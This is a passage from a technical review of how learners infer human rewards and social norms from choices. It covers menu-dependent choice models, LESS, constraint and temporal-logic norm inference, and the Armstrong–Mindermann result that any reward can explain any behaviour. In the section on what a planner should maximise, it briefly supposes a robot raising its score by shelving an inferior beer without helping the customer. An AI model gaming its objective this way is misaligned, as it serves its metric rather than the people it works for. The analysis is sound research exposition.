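The gains were much smaller on real data. On hotel searches from the travel site Expedia, FATE scored 0.197 and the best method without menu effects scored 0.164. Modeling menu effects raised the best score from 0.444 to 0.462 on one set of web search results and from 0.524 to 0.547 on another. Pfannschmidt and colleagues concluded that these data contain only limited menu dependence.

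FETA would also distort predictions about the apple guest, but in the opposite direction from the pairwise model, because it averages the effects of the other options instead of adding them. A second apple contributes half of its full effect on a menu of three, but only a ninth on a menu of ten. Adding unrelated fruit to the basket would therefore make FETA predict that the guest is less willing to take one of two apples.

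Networks like FATE mix all the interactions between options together, so it is hard to tell which ones matter. *DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds them one level at a time. Its first layer combines a description of each option with a summary of the menu, which produces pairwise effects. The second layer summarises those results and combines them with each option again, which adds the joint effects of two other options. The designer sets the highest level by choosing the number of layers.

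Limiting the number of options that can act jointly works better when the limit is built in from the start than when it is imposed after training. Zhang and colleagues generated artificial choices that involved joint effects of at most two other options. They trained an ordinary network on these choices and then removed its higher-level effects. Its error, measured as average negative log-likelihood, was 0.76, compared with 0.09 for DeepHalo with the same limit. The ordinary network matched DeepHalo only when it kept joint effects of up to nine other options, far more than the two in the data.

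### How much better are the predictions?

Zhang and colleagues tested DeepHalo on hotel bookings and on two surveys of travel in the San Francisco area, which Seshadri and colleagues had also used. The table shows the geometric mean of the probabilities that each model gave to the options people actually chose, in data held back from training. This equals e raised to minus the reported error.

| Data | Fixed utilities | Pairwise effects | DeepHalo |
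|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel bookings | 46.1% | 46.9% | 47.3% |
| Trips to work | 38.7% | 44.2% | 44.6% |
| Shopping trips | 17.8% | 20.8% | 21.7% |

Pairwise effects account for most of the improvement, especially in the travel data. On the shopping trips, a version of DeepHalo limited to joint effects of two other options fitted almost exactly as well as the unrestricted version.

Another baseline, an ordinary neural network, did better than the pairwise model on all three data sets. It must have used the rest of the menu to score each option, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as ignoring menu effects. The options in these data had no descriptions, and without them a network that scored each option separately could do no better than the model with fixed utilities.

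Two larger data sets did include descriptions, and much of the improvement on them came without menu effects. For 81,086 trips in London, the typical probability was 42.1% for the ordinary Boltzmann model and 50.5% for RUMnet, a neural version of a random utility model. DeepHalo raised it only slightly more, to 52.6%. For 275,609 Expedia transactions, with up to 38 hotels on a menu, the three figures were 7.2%, 7.6% and 8.0%, so RUMnet achieved about half of the improvement without menu effects.

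Better predictions also don't show that anyone's ranking depends on the menu. In the travel surveys, different people had different options. Someone who can't drive to work may differ from a driver in income, age or where they live, and in a model fitted only to menus and choices, the effects of those differences would appear as effects of the menu. Seshadri and colleagues' model predicted choices better than mixtures of several types of traveller with fixed utilities, but these mixtures did not allow a traveller's type to depend on the menu, so they could not have captured this kind of difference.

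Zhang and colleagues' paper includes an invented soft drinks market that raises the same issue. Coke and 7-Up each have half the sales when they are the only drinks. When Pepsi joins them, Coke falls to 1% and 7-Up stays at 50%. DeepHalo correctly detects that Pepsi lowers Coke's utility relative to 7-Up's. But sales would shift in the same way if half of customers always wanted a cola and nearly all of those customers preferred Pepsi to Coke, without anybody's ranking changing.

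### How varied must the menus be?

Seshadri and colleagues prove that data from menus of a single size cannot identify their model. For example, comparing chatbot responses only two at a time is not enough, however many annotators make the comparisons.

For example, if people choose a 80% of the time, b 10% and c 10% when all three options are available, then with fixed utilities they would choose a over b 89% of the time when those are the only options. The pairwise model can fit the same data while predicting 11% for that choice, or any other percentage.

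The model is identifiable if the data cover every menu of each of two sizes, unless those sizes are two and the full set. With ten options, all 45 pairs and all 120 triples would be enough. A model with no restrictions would need data from all 1,013 menus of two or more options. Even 165 menus would be hard to collect from one demonstrator, who may face the same few every day.

When the data are insufficient, a learner can add a penalty that favours small effects. This gives a single answer, but the penalty determines whatever the data left open. Seshadri and colleagues used such a penalty for a task in which people saw three nature photographs and picked the one least like the other two. The data had 3,355 triplets drawn from 120 photographs, while the full pairwise model would have 14,279 free parameters.

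Simpler versions of the pairwise model give each photograph two short lists of numbers, one for how it affects other photographs and one for how they affect it, and calculate each pairwise effect from these lists. With two numbers per list, the model has at most 476 free parameters. The simpler versions predicted held-out choices better than the full pairwise model, which in turn did better than a model with fixed utilities.

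This is some evidence that such models can predict choices from menus they have never seen. The photographs can form 280,840 triplets, so most of the held-back triplets were probably new. But every menu had three photographs, and everyone was following the same instruction. The travel surveys are weaker evidence because they had at most eight options and thousands of choices, so most held-back choices probably came from menus also in the training data.

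According to Zhang and colleagues' review, work since 2019 has added descriptions of the options, and then transformer networks like those in language models. These additions help the learner generalise to new options, but it still has to see enough different menus to learn which relations between options matter.

### When the options are paths

Near-duplicates are a particular problem when each option is a whole path, such as a driver's route or the movement of a robot arm. If one path goes left of an obstacle and an equally good one goes right, the Boltzmann formula predicts that a person takes each half the time. If three similar paths go right, it predicts that the person goes left only 25% of the time.

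Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, corrected for this by dividing each path's weight by how many similar paths there are:

P(ξ) ∝ exp(R(ξ)) / Σ s(ξ, ξ′).

Here R(ξ) is the reward of path ξ, and s(ξ, ξ′) measures its similarity to path ξ′, from 1 for paths with identical features down towards 0. The sum includes the path itself. If the three paths on the right count as identical, each gets a third of its usual weight, and the predicted probability of going left returns to 50%.

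An experiment with people recruited online tested the model, called LESS. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5% of participants went left. In a second group, which had one good path on the left and three on the right, 41% went left. For this group, LESS predicted 47.5% and the Boltzmann formula predicted 23%. The group had only 37 people, which is enough to reject the Boltzmann prediction but not to show that the LESS prediction is accurate.

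The correction also changes what a learner infers from a demonstration. A Boltzmann learner infers too little when many other paths resemble the demonstrated one, because it treats them as good alternatives that the person could just as easily have chosen, and it infers too much when few do. In simulations comparing LESS with the Boltzmann learner, the one whose model matched the demonstrator's behavior inferred the reward better. The benefit of the correction therefore depends on which model describes people better.

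Bobu and colleagues then had 12 people guide a robot arm as it carried a coffee mug. A learner can't list every path the arm could take, so it compares the demonstration with a random sample of paths. When the task was to keep the mug away from a laptop and the learner saw one demonstration, LESS gave more consistent results from sample to sample than the Boltzmann formula, provided the samples had no more than 100 paths. With 300 or more paths, the two methods did not differ significantly. When the learner pooled all 12 demonstrations, LESS was the less consistent method. The researchers didn't know the participants' true rewards, so they could not determine which method was more accurate.

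Unlike the pairwise model, LESS keeps the reward fixed and lets only the choice rule depend on the menu. It works well for near-duplicates that are about equally good, but it predicts the opposite of the attraction effect, in which adding an inferior option makes people more likely to choose the option it resembles. Suppose two dissimilar paths are equally good, and we add a third whose similarity to the right-hand path is 0.5 and whose reward is 3 lower. LESS cuts the right-hand path's weight by a third and predicts that almost nobody will take the new path, so the predicted share going left rises from 50% to 59%.

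Transport researchers have used a similar correction since 1999 in the path size logit model, which penalises routes that share roads with other routes. *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (Zhao and Liang, 2022) uses this model as a baseline for a method that infers a reward R(s, a | c). The context c includes facts such as the destination, the driver or the weather, but not the other options on the menu.

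The study used 24,470 taxi trips in Shanghai, on a network of 712 road links. Its method predicted routes better than path size logit and a standard dynamic discrete choice model. The method also did best for destinations that were not in the training data, even when trained on only 100 trips. For the 50 drivers with the most trips, learning a separate profile for each driver improved the predictions slightly.

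Remaining distance to the destination influenced the inferred reward more than any other feature. In a standard model, the benefit of getting closer to the destination would be part of Q, the long-run value of an action, and not part of its immediate reward. Zhao and Liang's reward therefore seems to mix what drivers want with how they plan to get it.

The same approach could handle the apple guest if c recorded whether the bowl held another apple, but a designer would have to know that this mattered. Zhao and Liang briefly examined a change of menu by removing a road link and showing how the predicted routes changed. The closure was hypothetical, so they had no real choices to compare with the predictions.

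### What should a planner maximise?

Suppose a robot can put either one apple or two in front of the guest. It needs to know which menu is better for the guest, but the guest's choices from each menu reveal only how the guest values the options on that menu relative to each other.

In the pairwise model, this ambiguity can reverse the robot's decision. Subtract 4 from every pairwise effect in the apple example. Each option's utility falls by 4 on the one-apple menu, where it has one companion, and by 8 on the two-apple menu, where it has two:

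| | Original effects | Every effect reduced by 4 |
|---|---|---|
| One apple: nothing, apple | 0, −3 | −4, −7 |
| Two apples: nothing, each apple | 0, 3 | −8, −5 |
| Menu with the higher best utility | Two apples | One apple |

Both versions predict that the guest takes an apple 5% of the time when only one is left and 98% of the time when there are two. But a robot that maximised the utility of the guest's best option would put out two apples under the first version and one under the second. Zhang and colleagues note the same limit for DeepHalo, which can identify how other options change the difference between two options' utilities but not the utilities themselves.

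The robot could assume that taking nothing is worth 0 on every menu, which would favour two apples. It can't test that assumption using choices from the two menus, but watching the guest choose between a table with one apple and a table with two would provide some evidence.

Even when utilities are comparable, a planner that can change the menu may raise an option's utility without helping anyone. If an inferior beer raises the estimated utility of a cheap one, a robot could increase its score by putting the inferior beer on the shelf, although the customer would go home with the same beer. By contrast, adding a second apple helps the guest, who can then eat one without being rude. The pairwise model represents both cases the same way, as a positive effect of one option on another.

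## Can a learner infer the norm separately from the reward?

A learner can often infer a norm separately from a reward if it sees a person choose both from menus where the norm applies and from menus where it doesn't. If it sees only menus where the norm applies, a rule against taking the last apple and a dislike of apples predict the same choices. The main methods for inferring norms avoid this problem by assuming the learner already knows the reward, or by describing behaviour with rules alone.

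### A norm or a dislike?

The learner has to find two things: a norm N, which determines the admissible set A_N(C) on each menu C, and a reward r, which ranks the options that remain. Bossert and Suzumura's theory takes the norm as given, but here the learner must infer it too. If the person chooses among the permitted options by the Boltzmann formula, then

P(x | C) = exp(β r(x)) / Σ exp(β r(y)) for every x in A_N(C), and 0 for every other option.

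The sum includes only the permitted options. The learner can use Bayes' rule to infer the norm and the reward together. The likelihood is the probability of the observed choices given both.

Suppose the learner has watched the apple guest choose five times from a menu with one apple and five times from a menu with two. The guest always refused the last apple and always took one of two. As before, β = 1 and taking nothing is worth 0. The table shows the likelihood of these choices under four hypotheses, including the best-fitting fixed reward of −0.35:

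| Hypothesis | One-apple menus | Two-apple menus | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apples are worth 2, and the guest may not take the last | 1 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Apples are worth 2, with a penalty of 5 for taking the last | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Apples are worth −0.35, with no norm | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.005 |
| Apples are worth −5, with no norm | 0.97 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

The ten choices favour the norm over the best fixed reward by about 150 to 1, but the learner's conclusion also depends on its priors. A learner that initially considered the norm 1,000 times less likely than the fixed reward would still favour the fixed reward by about 7 to 1. After ten choices from each menu, the evidence would favour the norm by about 23,000 to 1, and the same learner would favour the norm by 23 to 1.

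Likelihood alone can't identify the norm, because a norm that forbids everything except what the guest did gives the guest's choices a probability of 1. The learner therefore needs a prior that favours simple norms.

The choices also barely distinguish a strict rule from a penalty, and a penalty larger than 5 would fit them even better. They are strong evidence that the guest treats the last apple differently from other apples, but they hardly help a learner tell whether the guest would ever take it.

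If every menu has only one apple, the learner can't even tell whether the guest likes apples. The refusals have a likelihood of 1 under the norm and 0.97 under a strong dislike. More refusals don't help, because someone who values apples at −10 has a 96% chance of refusing 1,000 times in a row.

### What evidence would separate them?

The simplest remedy is to add a second apple. If the guest takes one, that choice favours the norm over a dislike of apples (a value of −5) by about 70 to 1. If the guest takes neither, that choice favours the dislike by about 16 to 1, although the guest might also be following a stricter norm, such as waiting for the host to eat first.

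Someone else can also choose for the guest. If the host puts the last apple on the guest's plate and the guest eats it happily, the guest probably doesn't dislike apples. The same change revealed what Sen's garden-party guest thought of the comfortable chair. The evidence is weaker if the guest eats the apple without enthusiasm, because refusing food from a host may also be rude.

A learner can also use people's reactions to a choice. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, point out that sanctions are evidence that a norm exists, as well as a motive to obey it. If the other guests frown when someone takes the last apple but not when someone takes one of two, the learner has evidence of a norm without knowing anyone's fruit preferences.

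The learner can also ask the guest, who might say "I'd love one, but it's the last." But a polite guest might equally say "No thanks, I'm full." The learner can avoid relying on the guest's account by asking other people what they consider appropriate, as Krupka and Weber did. These answers show what the norm is, but not whether this guest follows it.

### Searching for rules in temporal logic

In *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) replaced the reward with a rule written in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. In the care robot's rule, for example, "until" means that each signal stays in force until the opposite one arrives.

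The method gives each candidate rule two scores. The first is the rule's length in symbols, with shorter rules preferred. The second measures how well the rule explains the demonstrator's behaviour, and equals the violation cost of that behaviour minus the violation cost of random behaviour. The violation cost is the smallest number of time steps that must be deleted from a history for the rest to satisfy the rule, with later steps counting for less. A rule that every history satisfies gets a second score of zero, because both costs are zero. A good rule gets a very negative second score, because the demonstrator's behaviour satisfies it and random behaviour doesn't.

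To find good rules, a program starts with 100 candidates and repeatedly alters and recombines them for 50 generations. It keeps every rule that no other candidate beats on both scores. The designer must then choose among these rules by deciding how much additional explanatory power justifies an extra symbol.

We can apply a simplified version of the second score to the apple guest by counting violations over the ten menus without discounting. A random chooser picks each option on a menu equally often:

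| Rule | Guest's violations | Random chooser's average violations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never take the last apple | 0 | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| Never take an apple | 5 | 5.8 | −0.8 |
| Always take an apple | 5 | 4.2 | +0.8 |
| Take an apple if there are two, but not if there is one | 0 | 4.2 | −4.2 |

The best-scoring rule obliges the guest to take an apple when there are two. The guest takes one because apples taste good, but the model has no reward, so it can only represent this choice as a duty. The method can therefore describe the guest's behaviour well without separating the norm from the taste. The rule against taking the last apple would also survive, but only because it is shorter.

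A later experiment by Kasenberg and colleagues shows the same thing with demonstrators that followed no norm. Each demonstrator followed the best policy for a four-by-four grid in which every cell had a random reward. The program inferred rules about which cells to visit or avoid, then followed them in the same grid. Over 50 trials, it often earned nearly as much reward as the demonstrator.

Kasenberg and colleagues consider this a strength, because looking for norms can help predict an agent that has none. But it also means that successful prediction is no evidence of a norm. A rule such as "always be in the top corner" and a high reward for the top corner lead to the same behaviour in that grid. They could lead to different behaviour if the grid changed, for instance if a new cell had an even higher reward.

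The way the method scores a rule also matters when people try to obey but fail. In one of Kasenberg and Scheutz's tests, the demonstrator tried at every step to reach a good state, but each attempt had a 1% chance of success. When the method scored rules by the states the demonstrator reached, it found the correct rule, "always be in the good state", in 2 of 20 runs. In the other 18, it returned a rule that nothing could satisfy. When it scored rules by the demonstrator's actions, it found the correct rule in all 20 runs.

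The other test used a vacuuming robot that followed the rule "keep vacuuming until the room is clean". In every run, the program instead inferred "the room is always clean", which is simpler and led to identical behaviour. The two rules would allow different behaviour if the robot also had a broom, because only the first requires vacuuming.

The method is also slow. On the vacuuming test, which had only 77 states and five actions, the version that scored actions took about nine hours on average. The number of possible rules grows exponentially with their length, so the program is much more likely to find short rules than complicated ones. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that a reward could represent the goal in both tests, and that inverse reinforcement learning would probably have found it faster.

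They suggest that a learner could instead create new situations and ask the demonstrator to act in them. For the apple guest, this would mean putting out a second apple. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) similarly uses questions that tell candidate rules apart.

### Finding constraints when the reward is known

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with a known reward and infer what the demonstrator is forbidden to do. Their constraints are sets of forbidden state-action pairs. Adding a constraint to the decision process removes those actions from the menu in those states, leaving the admissible set.

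Scobee and Sastry's model applies the Boltzmann formula to whole courses of action. Because the probabilities must sum to one, forbidding something the demonstrator never did makes everything still permitted more likely, including what the demonstrator did. The best constraint is therefore the one that rules out the most behaviour we would expect from the reward, without ruling out any of the demonstrations. The method starts with no constraints and at each step adds the one that most raises the likelihood of the demonstrations, according to *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020), in which Malik and colleagues build on it.

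Suppose the learner knows that the guest values apples at 2. Without a norm, the guest would refuse a lone apple only 12% of the time, so five refusals in a row would have a probability of about 0.00002. A norm against taking the last apple raises that probability to 1, about 40,000 times higher. One-apple menus are now enough to infer the norm, because the learner already knows that the guest doesn't dislike apples.

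The answer depends on that assumption. If the guest dislikes apples, the learner sees the same refusals and infers the same norm, although none exists. The learner may also find too many norms, because forbidding anything the demonstrator never did raises the likelihood of the demonstrations at least slightly. The search therefore needs a stopping threshold.

Whether the learner finds the norm also depends on how it describes the state. If the description includes the number of apples, the method can forbid taking the last apple. Otherwise, it can only forbid taking apples at all, and the guest's choices from two-apple menus rule out that constraint, so the learner would find no norm.

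Scobee and Sastry also require every demonstration to respect a constraint. Because the mango lover leaves the last pear but takes the last mango, the learner could not infer a general rule against taking the last fruit, though it could still infer separate constraints for pears and apples. Scobee and Sastry say future work should allow for constraints that people generally respect but sometimes break.

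The learner needs a reward to start from. Sometimes it can plausibly assume a simple one, such as reaching a destination quickly. Scobee and Sastry also learn the reward from behaviour before the constraint applied. They recorded people walking through an empty space and learned a reward from that, then used that reward to detect an obstacle from the paths people took after it was added. For the apple guest, the learner could learn the reward from the two-apple menus. But it would need to know in advance that the norm didn't apply to them, which is part of what it is trying to find out.

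The original method best suits actions with predictable effects. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extends it to actions with uncertain effects and estimates how much risk the demonstrator would tolerate. This matters for norms because a person may accept a small chance of breaking one.

### Learning from many people at once

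A norm usually applies to many people, while tastes differ. If one person refuses the last apple, the reason may be personal, but if everyone does, a norm becomes more likely.

Suppose a fifth of people dislike apples and always refuse them, while everyone else takes an apple unless a norm forbids it. The learner initially gives the norm a 10% chance. After one guest refuses the last apple, the norm's probability rises to 36%. If the same guest refuses again, it stays at 36%, because someone who dislikes apples would refuse every time. But if two other guests also refuse, it rises to 93%. Watching several people can therefore reveal a norm even if every menu has just one apple. This depends on people's tastes varying independently. If the apple is visibly rotten, for example, everyone will refuse it without any norm.

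Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan built a learner that assumes everyone follows the same norms while pursuing their own interests. They tested it in a simulated world where agents earn reward by eating apples. Apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, and more slowly when the river is dirty. The norms include not emptying the orchard, cleaning the river if that is one's job, and paying the cleaner in apples.

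The learner considered 68 possible norms, each either a prohibition or an obligation with a deadline. For each norm, it worked out how the other agents would plan if that norm were in force, then used the Boltzmann formula to calculate how likely their actions were under that assumption. It updated the norm's probability by Bayes' rule after every step. To keep the calculation manageable, it evaluated each norm as if no others were in force.

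With three experienced agents following five norms, the learner accepted 83% of the real norms within 300 steps, at a 95% probability threshold. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan say that methods that learn habits by trial and error need millions of steps. However, only 32% of the norms the learner accepted were real, which implies about nine false norms for every four true ones. This share fell as the learner watched for longer. A quarter of the way through, it was 47%, although the learner had found only 25% of the real norms.

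Some false norms were near-copies of real ones. Because the learner evaluated each norm separately, finding one rule that explained the behaviour didn't reduce its confidence in another that explained it too. Other false norms came from situations that never arose. The agents cleaned the river regularly, so nobody moved around while it was very dirty, and the learner inferred that doing so was forbidden. If a host always refilled the bowl before it ran low, a similar learner might infer that nobody may take the last apple.

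The learner also missed a real norm because agents had trouble obeying it. Farmers were obliged to pay the cleaner, but they had to chase the cleaner to do it and often failed to pay in time. After 300 steps, the learner still gave this obligation a probability of only about 40%. Scoring attempts as well as results, as Kasenberg and Scheutz's better method did, might help.

Learners can create a norm by mistakenly believing it exists and obeying it. When Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan put three learners together with no established norms, the learners tried out possible norms, took each other's compliance as evidence that those norms existed, and converged on a shared set. Many of these norms served no purpose. An AI system that learned norms this way among people could strengthen a custom that began as a coincidence.

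This method doesn't fully solve the joint problem either. The learner uses what others want to calculate what they would do under each norm, and in the simulation it knows that they all want apples. If it didn't know who liked apples, it would also have to infer people's tastes.

### Can a norm be learned as a reward?

Some researchers doubt that norms need a separate method. *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) reduces constraint inference to ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The standard method adjusts the constraint in an outer loop. For each candidate constraint, it must find a policy that earns as much reward as possible while obeying the constraint, which requires repeatedly adjusting the penalty for violations. Hugessen and colleagues instead keep the known reward and learn a penalty to add to it.

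*Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, a post about this work, explains that the two approaches are equivalent for a broad class of constraints and reports that the simpler one performed as well as or better than dedicated constraint methods in simulation. In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) also ask whether a reward can absorb the constraint.

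A large enough penalty fits the apple guest's choices almost as well as a strict rule does, as long as the state includes the number of apples. The penalty also allows for the mango lover.

The two approaches still give different forecasts for a more tempting fruit. If the bowl holds a single mango worth 8, a learner that has inferred a penalty of 5 predicts that the guest takes it 95% of the time, while one that has inferred a strict rule predicts that the guest never does. Finding out which forecast is right for people would require changing the menu and observing what they choose, because good performance on simulated control tasks can't settle the question.

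In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) learned helpfulness as a reward from human data. They had 300 adults in the United States play a cooking game in which each player made onion soup on one side of a kitchen. The player on the left could put an onion on a bridge for the other player, who otherwise had to walk further to fetch one. Helping took time and therefore reduced the helper's score.

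In the first round, participants who identified as Latino shared 0.24 onions per soup on average, and those who identified as White shared 0.14. The researchers fitted a separate reward to each group's choices. Relative to a reward of 1 for having onions in one's own pot, the other player having an onion was worth 0.27 in the reward for Latino participants and 0.08 in the one for White participants. (The groups also differed in other ways: 78% of the White participants were women, compared with 52% of the Latino participants, and Oliveira and colleagues report that gender influenced behaviour too.)

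They then applied the rewards to six new kitchen layouts. The reward learned from Latino participants favoured sharing more in every one. They also tried a task in which an agent could keep its money or donate some to a poorer agent. They matched the onion features to money by hand, and the agent with the reward from Latino participants again gave more.

These tests changed what a player gave up by helping, but hardly changed the options available. In every layout, the player could give an onion or keep it, and the new task offered the same kind of choice with money. Andreoni and Miller likewise found that a fixed utility explained giving at different prices, but List's dictators gave much less once they could also take. A comparable test here would let players steal onions from each other and check whether the learned reward still predicted how many they shared. The new tests also included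 no human choices, so they show that the rewards produce different behaviour in new settings, but not that people would behave that way. Oliveira and colleagues suggest testing people on the donation task next.

The learned rewards also leave out the effect of having been helped. In the second round of the same study, half the participants played with a computer-controlled partner that gave them onions. These participants shared about twice as much in the third round as in the first, while those who had received no help shared about the same as before. The rewards were learned from the first round only, and their inputs don't include whether anyone has helped the player before, so they can't be used to distinguish someone who likes helping from someone who returns favours.

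An intermediate approach learns several rewards and a way of switching between them. In *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents*, Guo, Wang and colleagues give each norm its own reward, and the learner also infers how strongly each context activates each norm. A robot waiter, for example, avoids guests who don't want service and goes to those who do. If the number of apples were part of the context, the learner could infer one reward for eating apples and another for leaving the last one. But Guo and colleagues assume that the agent's actions don't affect the context, whereas a guest who takes one of two apples changes the context by leaving only one for the next guest.

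### Learning a person's values

Other work separates a person's values from how much the person cares about each. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) start with a list of values that matter in some setting and, for each value, learn a reward that measures how well an action serves it. They then learn each person's value system, meaning the weights that person puts on the values. They tested this in two simulations, one about firefighting and one about choosing routes through a road network based on Shanghai's.

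This could separate a guest's enjoyment of fruit from the guest's consideration for others. Two guests might agree that taking the last apple is inconsiderate but differ in how much they care. However, the reward for consideration has to depend on how many apples are left, so someone still has to include that number in the model. Because a person's total reward is a weighted sum, enough enjoyment can outweigh a lack of consideration, as with a single penalty.

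It can also be hard to tell which value motivated a choice. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues mention that correlations between values complicate learning in the route simulation. If the quickest road is usually also the cheapest, a driver's choices are weak evidence of whether speed or money matters more. Peschl (2021), in *Aligning AI with Human Norms*, gets some of this information by asking a person. His method first learns a separate reward from each of several demonstrators, then has the person compare pairs of behaviours and uses the answers to weigh the rewards against each other.

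### Using language models to suggest norms

Every method for learning explicit rules needs a source of candidate rules. Kasenberg and Scheutz searched among formulas built from a given list of facts, and Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan generated their 68 norms from templates. Neither method would find a rule about the last apple unless someone had included a way to express "last" in the facts or templates.

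Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that large language models could help, though they did not test this. A norm could be written as an ordinary sentence, such as "don't take the last one without asking", and a language model could judge whether behaviour complied with it. A language model could also translate written rules into formal ones, or supply the prior probability of each norm.

A good prior would reduce the amount of data needed. If a language model gave the last-apple norm a probability of 10% and the fixed reward 90%, five choices from each menu would raise the norm's probability to 94%. With the earlier prior of 1,000 to 1 against the norm, the same choices would raise it to only 13%.

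But a prior based on what people write about manners may be wrong for a particular household. Choices from two-apple menus could correct it, as could seeing somebody take the last apple without anyone minding. If the learner only sees one person refuse a lone apple, its conclusion will depend almost entirely on the language model's prior, and it could indefinitely mistake someone who dislikes apples for a polite guest.

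## How can a learner tell a mistake from a value?

The beer customer switches from the good beer to the cheap one when the shop adds an inferior beer, and the apple guest takes an apple only when there is a second one. In both cases, the person picks y from {x, y} and x from {x, y, z}. Most people would want a shopping assistant to help the customer ignore the inferior beer and a robot waiter to respect the guest's manners. The choices alone don't justify treating the two people differently, so the learner needs an assumption about which choices are mistakes.

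### Any reward can explain any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward together with a planner. The planner is a function that turns a reward into a policy, and it includes all the person's biases. The learner sees only the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward, because a planner can output the same policy for every reward.

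Even opposite rewards can explain the same policy:

| Bowl and action | Reward if the guest always picks the best action | Reward if the guest always picks the worst action |
|---|---|---|
| One apple, take nothing | 1 | −1 |
| One apple, take it | 0 | 0 |
| Two apples, take nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Two apples, take one | 1 | −1 |

Both guests leave the apple when there is only one and take one when there are two. A robot that maximised the reward in the last column would do the opposite at every bowl.

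Opposite rewards can fit the same choice even if we exclude people who always pick the worst action, who are rare. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Only one possible hand would beat hers, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, so the two compare hands and the winner takes the money. She may want the money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, based on his confidence, that he will.

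In practice, we could watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but point out that the test already assumes a great deal about how she plans. Observing a person in more environments can resolve the ordinary ambiguity about rewards if the learner knows how the person plans, but it can't separate mistakes from values when the learner doesn't, because a different planner can explain the new behaviour too.

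Without assumptions about the planner, the learner can't even choose a safe policy. Suppose it must choose between two actions whose rewards lie between −1 and 1. If it picks one, the other may be better by 2. The best it can do is toss a coin, which limits the expected loss to 1.

### Simplicity does not help

A learner might prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward. Any pair that fits the guest can be used to generate the guest's policy, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. Three absurd pairs come close to this minimum:

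- a planner that ignores the reward, and a reward of 0 for everything
- a planner that picks the highest immediate reward, and a reward of 1 for whatever the guest does
- a planner that picks the lowest immediate reward, and a reward of −1 for whatever the guest does

Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward turns a sensible explanation into its opposite and adds almost nothing to the program's length. The learner therefore can't use simplicity to tell whether the guest likes being polite or hates it. These results hold for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly.

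Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that an explanation people would find reasonable is longer than the absurd ones. It would have to specify how strongly each bias affects each choice. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

A learner can rule out the perverse guest by assuming that people usually choose what is good by their own standards. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, and they hope that a few of these, with enough data, will be sufficient. People must already share some normative assumptions, since they often agree about who is being irrational. But this one doesn't distinguish the beer customer from the apple guest, because both behave sensibly most of the time.

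### Specifying the biases in advance

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) adds two departures from rationality, false belief and hyperbolic discounting, to the learner's model of a person. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward that arrives after a delay d counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. With k = 1 and d in days, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 to the person now, so they take $100 today instead. But $100 in 30 days is worth about $3.23 now and $110 in 31 days about $3.44, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum, then changes their mind when the $100 becomes available.

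A simulated diner chose a doughnut shop on two trips and a vegetarian café on one. A learner whose model of the diner leaves out the discounting bias infers that the diner prefers doughnuts and treats the café trip as noise. When the model included the bias, it gave a probability of 59% that the diner preferred the café. On the café trip, the diner had taken a longer route that avoided a doughnut shop, which makes sense for someone who expects to be tempted.

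Evans and colleagues then asked 50 people what the diner preferred, and 54% said the café, which is not clearly more than half given the reported margin of error of 7 percentage points. When people had already seen the diner choose the café twice, they rated temptation as the best explanation for ending up at the doughnut shop. Without that background, they more often suggested a false belief or a plain preference.

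Chan and colleagues found that a known bias can also make choices more informative. For example, an optimist who risks falling into a hole to reach the larger of two rewards reveals which one is larger. A rational person would avoid the hole whichever reward was larger, so their choice wouldn't reveal this.

The list of biases may be incomplete, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, and it determines what the learner treats as a mistake. If the list includes the attraction effect but not manners, the learner might mistake the second apple for a decoy and conclude that the guest doesn't really want an apple.

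### Learning the biases or deriving them

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, explored learning a person's biases along with the reward. Given the impossibility result, the learner still needs some assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann mention that it can either start from a planner that is close to noisily rational and adjust it to fit the behaviour, or learn the planner from examples in which the reward is known.

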